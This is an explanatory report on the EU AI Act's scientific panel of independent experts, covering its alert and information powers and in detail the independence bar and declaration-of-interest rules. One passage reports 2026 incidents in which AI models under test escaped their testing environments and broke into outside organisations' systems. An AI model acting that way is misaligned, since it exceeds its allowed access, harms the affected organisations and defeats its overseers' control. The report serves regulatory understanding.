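# Independence rules for the EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts

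## What the scientific panel is and what it can do

The scientific panel of independent experts ("the panel") is a group of up to 60 specialists who advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, on enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules also bind companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

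A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for money or for free. Providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for the authorities and for businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content.

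Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", have heavier duties. They must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through products built on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) gives examples including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

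The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible for enforcement. The Act's definitions treat every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the two are hardly separate in law. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

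### The panel's tasks

Article 68 of the Act creates the panel, and its third paragraph lists the panel's tasks, which include much more than issuing alerts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*).

The panel's first listed task is to warn the AI Office of possible systemic risks. The panel also does the slower work of helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outsiders use to score models. It contributes to other enforcement tools and templates as well.

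The panel also advises on whether a given model counts as one with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of registered users. Scientific advice probably matters most in these cases, because no single number settles them and the decision determines whether the provider takes on the heavier duties.

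The remaining tasks concern national governments. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products sold there obey the law and enforce the AI Act for most AI systems. They may ask for the panel's help, including in cross-border cases. An authority must explain why it needs help, and the AI Office has two weeks from a complete request to decide whether the need is real and proportionate, taking into account the panel's capacity and fair access for other countries. The panel also supports the AI Office in the "Union safeguard procedure", which settles disputes over one country's measures against an AI system.

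A separate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) (the Implementing Regulation), sets out how the panel does this. For each task, the Commission may appoint a member as rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, after consulting the panel's Chair, rather than have all sixty members write an opinion together. It pays them if the AI Office asked for the task. Members can also start work on their own initiative, including a warning to the AI Office, but they have no right to a fee for it. They can gather evidence at hearings with outsiders. If at least three members want a hearing, the Chair may ask the Secretariat (staff from the AI Office and from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service) to organise it. The list of participants and the conclusions become public.

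Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can also appoint experts from the panel to evaluate a model on its behalf, a role that brings them much closer to the companies. Before appointing a member, the Commission must consider whether the evaluation would affect their impartiality in any panel task already under way. If it would, the panel task goes to someone else.

### How a qualified alert works

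The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Article 90 of the Act allows the panel to issue one if it has reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, which would place it in a stricter regulatory class. The second ground does not require an incident to have happened.

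Members may start drafting an alert at any time, but issuing it requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes on a full panel. Members who step aside because of a conflict of interest may complicate the count. The Commission says it requires a majority because an alert can have serious implications for the provider. The panel may add more detailed procedures of its own.

The alert must identify a contact point at the provider and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel submits the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct, modify or withdraw it. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to deal with it. The process can take longer, because the Office may ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.

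At the end of the review, the AI Office can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 to request documents or information, evaluate the model, or request measures from the provider. Before doing so, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board ("the Board"), where the member states sit. The Secretariat, in consultation with the Chair, then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. The Implementing Regulation does not prevent the Secretariat from appointing the same people who drafted the alert, so a member could help start a case and then advise on how it should end.

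Otherwise the AI Office closes the alert. The Implementing Regulation does not require the Office to tell the panel why, even though it must give reasons when it turns down the panel's requests for information, which are less serious than alerts.

### How the panel obtains information from a provider

The panel must go through the AI Office to demand documents from companies such as OpenAI or Google. A rapporteur working on one of the panel's tasks makes the request, but at least a third of the members, 20 on a full panel, must first authorise it.

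The request must show that the rapporteur could not carry out the task without the information, and that the amount, scope and detail requested do not exceed what the task requires. The AI Office weighs necessity and proportionality against the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, again within two weeks of a complete request. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to demand the information from the provider. If it refuses, it notifies the panel and gives reasons. It reports regularly to the Board on the requests it receives and its decisions, so the member states would notice a pattern of refusals.

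Twenty members may vote for a request, but at most three people, the rapporteur and the two contributors, may see the reply. They have access for a limited time, through secure means that the AI Office supplies. Before getting access, the rapporteur must declare that they will use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it safe. The Office can still deny access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

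Members who start preparing an alert on their own have no rapporteur unless the Commission appoints one, and without a rapporteur they cannot ask for a provider's documents. An alert prepared without the Commission's involvement would therefore probably have to rely on published research, the members' own tests and whatever the provider has chosen to disclose. This limitation matters less because an alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk, and the AI Office is responsible for finding out whether the suspicion is right.

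### The Advisory Forum, where industry has seats

The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel, and the difference between the two bodies explains much about the panel's rules. The Forum deliberately includes industry. Under Article 67 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial half, small and larger firms.

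The European Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to its *AI Advisory Forum* page. The Forum also has five permanent members: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three European standards bodies. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, ECNL, a European organisation concerned with non-profit law, counted 36 members from registered non-profits and complained that only a fifth of the seats went to groups working for rights and the public interest.

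At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent its commercial views and one to represent its non-commercial views. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the commercial co-chair is the chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells an AI-powered analytics platform. That job is part of her qualification for the Forum, but it would almost certainly keep her off the scientific panel, whose members may not work for a provider of AI systems.

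The Forum's remit is wide and includes technical standards and the practical difficulties of applying the Act. It gives opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the Board asks for them, but it cannot issue a qualified alert. Someone who speaks for an interest group can usefully tell the Commission what a rule would cost that group, but everyone involved will give the advice less weight because of that interest. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so the Commission is supposed to be able to take their advice without making that adjustment.

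### From the Act to the first meetings

The panel took nearly two years to assemble. The Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation on 7 March 2025 and opened its call for expression of interest ("the call") on 16 June, with applications due by 14 September. Article 68 began to apply on 2 August 2025, while applications were still open, and DLA Piper (2025) noted that month that the panel's work was "subject to delay". On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a full panel of 60 for a two-year term. The delay did limited harm to enforcement, because the Commission could not investigate or fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. By then the panel had held its first meeting.

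The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act between the appointments and the start of enforcement. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left Article 68 unchanged. The full list of changes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has no entries between Articles 64 and 69 or between Articles 77 and 95, so the provisions on alerts, information requests and evaluations are also unchanged. The amendment affects the panel only slightly. Member states that use its experts may have to pay for them, now at the same rate as the Commission pays. The AI Office gains a right to adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget. It can also appoint other independent experts and auditors when it supervises certain AI systems, notably those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, which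 gives it a source of outside expertise besides the panel.

The panel's first substantial business arose from a series of accidents in the summer of 2026, when AI models under test broke into the computer systems of real organisations. One OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google disclosed a similar case in September. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty. The European Commission's page on the panel lists the subjects as loss-of-control incidents, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build more capable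 AI.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

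The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that since 9 October the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies. The Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Either the members produced their questions within days of the special meeting or the questions went into a later round. The Commission describes this as a contribution to the AI Office's own requests and mentions neither of the panel's special procedures, a qualified alert or a formal request by a third of the members. The panel's first known influence on a case thus came through ordinary advice.

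In the rest of the November meeting, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics for future work. They then discussed the scope of initial projects on evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

### Why independence matters for this work

A full answer to the questions sent to OpenAI and Anthropic would describe how each company contains its models, where containment failed and how the company responded. Competitors and attackers would want that information. Panel members do not see it automatically, but the rules allow a rapporteur and two contributors to see it, and a member who evaluates a model for the Commission may learn more. Each member signs a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss one who breaks it,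 but a competitor would still have whatever information it had already received.

The panel's advice can also cost a provider a great deal of money. Every sanction requires a decision by the Commission or its AI Office, but 31 votes on the panel can put a model under review. That review can lead to an evaluation, a designation that brings heavier duties, or corrective measures, and eventually to fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A member with a stake in the provider under review would have a reason to find the evidence for an alert insufficient, and one with a stake in a competitor would have a reason to find it sufficient. Outsiders could mistake either conclusion for honest scientific judgement, because the evidence on these risks is often uncertain enough for unbiased experts to disagree.

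Article 68 therefore requires the experts to be independent of any provider, work impartially and objectively, take no instructions from anyone, and publish a declaration of their interests.

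## Independence from providers: the bar on employment and contracts

Three legal texts require panel members to be independent of AI providers. The AI Act does not define this independence. The Implementing Regulation and the call for applications turn the requirement into a ban on working for a provider or having a contract with one (the provider bar), but they differ on when the ban starts and which contracts it covers.

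The table compares the wording of Article 68, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, with the European Commission's Implementing Regulation and the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) ("the call").

| Text | Core wording | When it applies | Which ties it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 68(2)(b) of the Act | "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models" | No period given | Not defined |
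| Article 10(2) of the Implementing Regulation | "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" | The term of office | Those "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity" |
| The call | Not "an employee of, or in a contractual relationship with a provider" | The time of application and the term of office | All jobs and contracts |

The Act takes precedence over the Regulation, which takes precedence over the call. The Act requires members to be independent of "any" provider, including companies whose products the panel will never examine. A consultancy contract with a start-up that sells software for reading X-rays therefore counts, just as a contract with OpenAI does. A member with a forbidden tie cannot satisfy Article 68 by sitting out the cases that involve that provider. The Act also puts the burden of proof on the experts, who must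 be "able to demonstrate" their independence.

Article 10(2) says experts must be independent, "requiring that" they have no such job or contract. If that phrase were a complete definition, a member who owned a tenth of a lab would count as independent of it as long as she had no such job or contract with it. The phrase makes more sense as a minimum, because an implementing regulation cannot narrow the law it implements, and Article 68(2)(b) is not limited to jobs and contracts. Article 10(3) also requires experts to declare any interest that may compromise their independence, which would be odd if only jobs and contracts could do so. The Commission can therefore probably reject a candidate who meets Article 10(2) for failing the Act's own test.

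The closing words of Article 10(2), beginning "which could affect", come straight after the reference to the term of office, so it is unclear what they describe. If they describe both jobs and contracts, the Commission can overlook either kind of tie when it is too remote to matter, but if they describe only contracts, every employee of a provider is excluded, whatever the job. The comma before "which" also allows a reading in which the words limit nothing and merely explain what is wrong with such ties. The EU published the Regulation in 24 equally authentic languages, and a court would compare them before choosing a reading. Applying the words to both jobs and contracts is probably the only reading that allows the Commission to fill the panel, because so many organisations count as providers.

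The call is stricter than the Regulation because it applies the bar from the time of application, while Article 10(2) applies it only from the start of the term. Under the Regulation alone, an engineer at a lab could have applied and promised to resign if chosen, but the call required her to resign before she knew whether she would get a seat, which pays only for particular tasks. Few people would do that, so the rule probably kept out some candidates with the most recent knowledge of how labs work. But it spared the Commission from choosing among people who were still drawing a lab's salary.

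The call also drops the qualifier, so read alone, it excludes anyone with any contract with any provider. The legal force of this exclusion is unclear. Article 3(1) of the Regulation makes the call's selection criteria the basis for appointments, which suggests that the Commission may set stricter conditions in those criteria. But the bar appears in the call's description of the panel's composition, and the list of selection criteria restates the plain requirement of Article 68 without mentioning jobs or contracts. A candidate rejected over a trivial contract could fairly argue that the Regulation's qualifier protected her too.

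### How the bar narrowed between the draft and the final text

The European Commission first proposed a broader rule in its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024). It published the draft on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, quotes the two most relevant passages in its response, *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024).

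| Provision | Draft, October 2024 | Final text, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(3), selection criteria | "independence, impartiality, objectivity and absence of conflict of interest" | "independence from any provider", with "impartiality and objectivity" as a separate criterion and no mention of conflicts |
| Article 10(2), the bar | Experts "shall not have financial or other interests in a provider" | Experts may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider, with the qualifier "which could affect" their independence |

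The draft excluded members with a financial or other interest in a provider, while the final rule excludes only those with a particular legal relationship to one. A single share in Microsoft is a financial interest in a provider, and since the quoted sentence has no minimum amount, it might have excluded people whose savings are in an ordinary index fund. The final Article 10(2) does not mention shares. A spouse's job at a lab, or an unpaid advisory post without a contract, could have counted as an "other interest" under the draft. The final rule bars neither, but members report both in the declaration of interests.

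The final text is broader than the draft in one respect, because it includes the word "contractual". People who pay for a chatbot have a contract with the AI company but hardly an interest in it, so the draft would not have barred them from the panel. The final text would bar them if it did not also include the qualifier.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that the Commission had made significant changes on sensitive matters, including conflicts of interest. The Regulation's recitals contain no reason for that change.

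Many summaries of the rule are unreliable. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) correctly noted the narrowing and that the final text does not expressly rule out work for copyright holders or think tanks. But it said the bar covered only providers of general-purpose models, when the bar covers providers of any AI system. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quoted the bar without its qualifier. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the requirement as "No conflicts of interest", which is closer to the draft. A notice on an online forum, *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, listed any "financial interest" among the forbidden ties. This may have deterred people with shares in a lab from applying, although neither the Regulation nor the call automatically excluded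 them.

### What the respondents wanted

ICCL had been pressing for a stricter rule since before the draft appeared. In September 2024 it sent the Commission a letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, arguing that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL wrote that the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest in such an environment and should avoid them altogether. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who held that conflicts must be eliminated because nobody can manage them. ICCL also warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial.

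This position has two weaknesses. First, Article 68(4) of the Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest", so the legislators evidently expected some to arise. Second, there may be too few neutral experts. ICCL told the Commission that it could easily fill the panel with excellent, impartial academics, since the Commission and the member states fund the best ones. But the same letter cited Jonathan Kanter, then a senior US antitrust official, on how rare it had become to meet "a truly neutral academic expert". If his remark holds for AI, sixty such experts would be hard to find. ICCL's fallback was to send experts with conflicts to the Advisory Forum.

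In its November response to the draft, ICCL praised the wording on conflicts of interest and asked for two changes. It wanted Article 10(3) to state that a conflict in the declaration makes an expert ineligible. It also wanted the Commission to amend Recital 6, which had the Chair and the Secretariat consider possible conflicts when they assigned tasks. ICCL found this inconsistent with the draft's requirement that the Commission select only people without conflicts.

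In the final text, the Commission resolved the inconsistency in the opposite way. It deleted "absence of conflict of interest" from the selection criteria and kept possible conflicts as a factor in assigning tasks, in both Recital 6 and Article 7(1). ICCL had more success on procedure. It had asked for a deadline for the AI Office to process the panel's requests, and the final text sets a two-week deadline for requests for providers' information.

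Other respondents said less about independence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international professional society, replied through its Europe Technology Policy Committee. ACM's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) asked the Commission to define the panel's work before fixing its size, to seek skills in fields such as ethics, law and behavioural science, and to reconsider the limit of three experts per country where rare expertise exists only in certain regions. The committee did not comment on the provider bar, but its concern about scarcity counts against ICCL's position, because a stricter bar would shrink a pool of candidates that the nationality limits already restrict.

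In its *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, asked the Commission to publish declarations of interest within two weeks. The final text requires publication "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. The institute proposed no change to the bar on employment and contracts with providers.

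### Who counts as a provider

Many organisations not usually thought of as AI companies are providers under the Act. The definition in Article 3(3) includes public authorities and agencies. An organisation that sells nothing can still meet it by putting an AI system into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. A hospital that develops a tool to rank emergency patients by urgency is therefore a provider. So is a ministry that commissions a fraud-detection system from a contractor and runs it under the ministry's name, or a university that builds a chatbot to answer applicants' questions.

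An individual can also be a provider, such as a researcher who puts her own AI app on the market. It is unclear what independence from "any provider" means for her. Article 10(2) does not resolve this, because a person cannot be her own employee.

Two limits in the Act narrow the definition of a provider for academics. The Act does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university also places a model on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. A university that shares a model with other researchers may fall outside the definition on either ground. Its position is less clear if it offers the model to businesses and the public.

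Even so, the breadth of the definition matters for this panel because most of its members work in academia, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. A large university almost certainly runs some AI system that it built or commissioned. If every job with a provider were disqualifying, few professors at such universities could serve. The Commission appointed mostly academics anyway, so it presumably tolerates jobs that could not affect a member's independence, even though the call has no such exception. In its *Pharma Mar* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered the comparable problem of experts who work for university hospitals.

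The Commission may itself be a provider, because the Act also applies to EU institutions that act as providers. If the Commission builds an AI assistant for its staff, every panel member it pays as a rapporteur arguably has a contract with a provider. The drafters presumably did not intend the bar to cover such contracts.

However, the definition leaves out organisations with a large stake in the panel's work. An investment fund that owns part of a lab, a foundation that depends on a lab founder's donations, and a publisher that is suing a lab over training data are not providers unless they have AI systems of their own. A member may work for any of them without breaching Article 10(2), though she may have to declare the tie and the Commission may find that it creates a conflict of interest.

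### The paid chatbot account

Read literally, the call excludes anyone who pays for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because they have a contract with a provider. People who use the free versions are generally excluded too, because they accept the terms of service. So are many people who have never used a chatbot, since banks, insurers and email services that run their own AI systems are providers and have contracts with their customers. Practically nobody would be left to appoint, and those excluded would include the researchers the panel most needs, because testing a commercial model normally means opening an account and paying for access.

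The qualifier in Article 10(2) avoids this result. An ordinary subscription could not realistically affect anyone's view of whether a model poses a systemic risk. The customer pays the provider, on the same terms as everyone else, and would lose little if the provider closed the account. The Commission can therefore ignore such a contract on an ordinary reading of the Regulation. The call has no qualifier, but the Commission published it only three months after adopting the Regulation and stated in it that the panel's composition would comply with the Regulation, so it can hardly have meant to exclude every customer of an AI company.

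A drawback of "could affect" is that it has no clear boundary. "Could" sets a low threshold, since the Commission does not have to show that a contract has influenced anyone, but the Regulation lists no factors to consider. The reasons why a subscription is harmless suggest some: who pays whom, whether the provider gives the member better terms than it gives the public, how much she would lose if it ended the arrangement, and whether the contract restricts what she can say.

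That last factor can affect a panel member's independence even when no money is involved. Suppose a lab lets selected outsiders test a model before release if they promise to clear any publication with the lab first. A panel member who had signed such an agreement might need the lab's permission before she could describe a dangerous flaw.

### Five invented cases

Suppose an evaluator works for a small firm that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and the firm has a contract with a lab but she does not. Article 10(2) concerns the expert's own job and contracts, so it does not exclude her, and neither does the call. This holds unless the firm is itself a provider because it markets its own AI systems.

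Whether an evaluator employed by a testing firm is independent of a lab that hires the firm, in the sense of Article 68(2)(b), is a matter of judgement. If the lab pays for half of the firm's work, she could lose her job for supporting an alert against the lab, which is a stronger pressure than many personal contracts would create. A freelancer who did the same tests for the same lab would have a contract in her own name, and the bar would almost certainly exclude her. If she set up a one-person company to sign the contract, a literal reading would allow her onto the panel, though the Commission would have good reason to treat the contract as hers. The employed evaluator might also have a contract of her own with the lab if it made her sign a personal confidentiality agreement.

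In mid-2026, the AI Office was still working out what to expect of evaluators hired by providers. The European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualification standards these evaluators should meet.

The draft would have excluded a former employee who left a lab three years ago but still holds shares in it, because she has a financial interest in a provider. Under the final text, the result may depend on the legal form of her holding. Ordinary shares in a listed company usually involve no separate contract with the company. Stock options do, and so may shares in a private lab that she can sell only on the lab's terms. Article 10(2) might therefore exclude one former employee but not another with the same amount of money at stake.

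The Act's own test deals with both better. Someone whose savings depend on a lab's valuation is not independent of the lab in any ordinary sense, even if she has no contract with it. The Commission would still have to decide how large a holding is too large, and neither Article 68 nor Article 10 gives a figure.

Suppose a professor uses free computing credits from a cloud company that also develops AI models. If her university signed the agreement, she has no contract with the company, so the bar doesn't exclude her, for the same reason it doesn't exclude the evaluator. If she accepted the terms herself, she has a contract, and the outcome depends on the qualifier. A small grant that any academic can get by filling in a form is much like a subscription. Credits that keep her whole research group running are different, especially if they come up for renewal during her term, because she then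 has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The text does not show where to draw the line between these. ICCL's argument about industry money in universities applies most directly here, since such support can influence a researcher even if the company never asks for anything. The declaration form at least includes a question about "non-monetary support" to the candidate or her research entity.

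A university that has placed its own model on the EU market is a provider, so an academic who works there is a provider's employee. The call's wording excludes her. Under the Regulation's wording, her eligibility depends on her role, provided that the qualifier covers employment as well as contracts. A law professor who has never met the developers gains nothing from the model's success. The computer scientist who led the project may owe her reputation and her next grant to the model, and on the panel she would be judging its competitors. Colleagues in her department fall somewhere in between. If the qualifier covered only contracts, the law professor would also be excluded, which is a good reason to reject that reading.

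The bar has no look-back period, so it does not apply to an expert who left a lab last month, however senior she was, as long as she has no agreement with the lab that outlasts the job. Departing employees often still have a contractual duty of confidentiality. If that duty only protects trade secrets, it would probably not affect her independence. A promise not to criticise the lab would, because she could hardly support an alert about its models without breaking it. Even without such a promise, the Commission could doubt her independence under Article 68, and the declaration form requires her to list jobs from the past five years.

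### Before, during and after the term

The lack of a look-back period mattered less for the first panel than it might have, because the appointments took so long. Anyone who resigned from a lab in April 2026, weeks before the Commission announced the members, was too late to qualify because they still worked there when applications closed in September 2025.

The call applies the bar at the time of application and throughout the term, but not in the months between application and appointment. A candidate could have applied, worked for a lab over the winter and left before her appointment without breaching either version of the bar. She would have had to update her declaration before joining the panel, so the Commission would have known about the job and could have weighed it under Article 68.

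The Commission normally replaces members it dismisses with people from a reserve list. Those people hold no office yet, so Article 10(2) does not stop them from working for a lab while they wait. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Commission to fill vacancies through a fresh call, partly because other experts might have become available since the first one. The final text allows a fresh call only "where necessary", so someone who left a lab too late to apply in 2025 will probably have to wait for the next panel.

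A member who takes a job with a provider during her term must update her declaration. The AI Office can then dismiss her but does not have to, because Article 10(5) provides only that it "may take all appropriate measures". The Regulation has no rule on what happens to a qualified alert if the deciding vote for it came from a member in breach of the bar.

A member can work for anyone, including an AI lab, from the day after she leaves the panel. She can also discuss the job while still serving, since talks are not yet a contract. The declaration form requires her to report "upcoming activities", which should cover a job she has accepted but not one she hopes for. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which the Regulation applies to members, forbids them to disclose professional secrets even after their duties end, so a former member may not pass a competitor's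 documents to her new employer. But the article does not stop a member from treating a future employer leniently while she is on the panel.

A ban on such jobs would reduce that risk, but it would make recruitment harder. The Commission pays members only for particular tasks, and many researchers would be unwilling to give up industry work for years afterwards in exchange for an occasional fee.

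## What members must declare

A member can own shares in a lab, live on a foundation's grant or be married to a lab's employee without breaching the provider bar. The public can learn of such ties mainly through the declaration of interests.

Article 10(3) of the Implementing Regulation requires experts to declare any interest that may compromise their independence, impartiality or objectivity, or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so. The declaration form is in Annex I of the call. It closely follows the European Commission's *Standard declaration of interests (DOI) form*, which is for people applying to join its other expert groups in a personal capacity. Candidates answer yes or no to eight questions and give details for every yes. The Commission rejects an application if the form is incomplete. If a candidate answers yes, the Commission decides afterwards whether the interest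 amounts to a conflict, so the answer does not automatically disqualify them.

### The eight questions

| Question | What the candidate must declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment, consultancy and legal representation | Jobs, consultancy, advisory services, legal representation, unpaid posts | Past five years |
| 2. Managing and advisory bodies | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with a vote on its output | Past five years |
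| 3. Research support | Grants, rents, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support, to the candidate or her research entity | Past five years |
| 4. Financial interests | An investment of more than €10,000 in one company, or one that carries at least 5% of its voting rights | Current holdings only |
| 5. Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current rights only |
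| 6. Public statements and positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process; posts in which the candidate represented interests or defended an opinion | Past five years for opinions and testimony, none stated for posts |
| 7. Close family | Relatives' interests that could cast doubt on the candidate's independence | None stated |
| 8. Other information | Anything else that could cast doubt on it | None stated |

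The first four questions concern only organisations "with an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel". The form does not define that field. It obviously includes AI labs, but a bank that uses AI to score loan applications is a harder case. The panel mostly deals with general-purpose models but also helps national authorities with other AI systems, so a cautious candidate would list the bank.

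A scientist who advises a lab without a vote can answer no to question 2, on advisory bodies. They must still declare this work under question 1, on jobs, because "services as an advisor" count as consultancy there.

Question 3 covers support to "the research entity to which you belong", which could mean a research group, a department or a whole university. If it meant the whole university, almost every academic would have to answer yes, and readers would learn very little from the answer. A professor at a large university can also hardly know every company that has supported it in five years. Most candidates probably take the phrase to mean their own group or institute.

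Intellectual property matters even for a panel of mostly academic researchers, because the panel helps to choose methods for testing models. A member who owns the rights to a commercial testing tool could profit if the panel recommended it.

Question 6 counts past opinions as interests only if the candidate stated them on behalf of an organisation or defended them as the holder of an office or other position. Someone who testified as an expert witness for a lab in a copyright case must declare it, as must someone who told a parliament on a charity's behalf that the AI Act was too weak. Someone who made the same argument on her own blog need not declare it, so the form may omit a candidate's best-known views.

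Close family means a spouse or registered partner, parents, and children, including stepchildren. Siblings and unregistered live-in partners do not count. The definition is still wider than the one the EU's food safety agency, EFSA (2025), applies to its own experts, which covers children and parents only if they depend on the expert financially. For example, a panel candidate must consider a financially independent adult daughter who works in the industry, whom EFSA's definition would exclude. Candidates need to declare only what they know about their relatives, and they must tell those relatives that the Commission will collect the information and may publish it.

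### Companies and non-profits

The form divides organisations into two classes. A "legal entity" is any enterprise whose funding is "significantly derived from commercial sources", whether it is a company, a trade association or a research institute. A person's own business or law office also counts as a legal entity. A "body" is a governmental, international or non-profit organisation.

Questions 2, 3 and 6 cover both classes, so members must declare a seat on a charity's board or a government grant if the organisation has an interest in the panel's field. Question 4 covers only legal entities, which makes little difference because non-profits rarely have shareholders.

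Question 1 covers paid work for a "natural or legal entity" but unpaid posts in a "legal entity or other body". Read literally, this means a volunteer at an AI safety charity must declare the role, but a salaried researcher there need not. The difference is probably a drafting mistake, since the space for answers has a column for the "name of entity or body". The salaried job would appear in the candidate's CV anyway.

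The rules do not define "significantly" as a percentage, so a non-profit that tests models and gets a third of its income from labs could be classed as a body, a legal entity or both. EFSA avoids some of this uncertainty by defining a public institution partly as one that receives more than half of its budget from public sources. Even with a clearer definition, the candidate would not have to say which class an organisation belongs to or where its money comes from.

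### One candidate's form

Suppose a researcher worked at a lab from June 2020 to June 2023 and still owns €40,000 of its shares. The shares come with no contract that would breach the provider bar. She also owns €9,000 of shares in a second lab. A private foundation funds her current research, and her husband works for a cloud company that rents computers to AI developers. She applied in September 2025. If the Commission appoints her, the public can learn the following from her form.

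| Interest | Question | What readers learn | What they do not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years at the lab | 1 | The lab, the dates and a description of the work | Her salary there |
| €40,000 of the lab's shares | 4 | The lab, and that she has a stake above the threshold | What the stake is worth |
| €9,000 of the second lab's shares | None | Nothing | That she owns them |
| Foundation grant | 3 | The foundation, the dates and a description | The amount, and how the foundation got its money |
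| Husband's job | 7 | His employer and the dates, if she considers the job relevant | His pay |

She may add any of the missing details in the space for a description, but no column requires them.

She has to declare her job at the lab because most of it fell within the five years before she applied. If she fills in a new form after June 2028, when the first panel's term ends, she can leave the job out. Readers would then have to find it in her CV.

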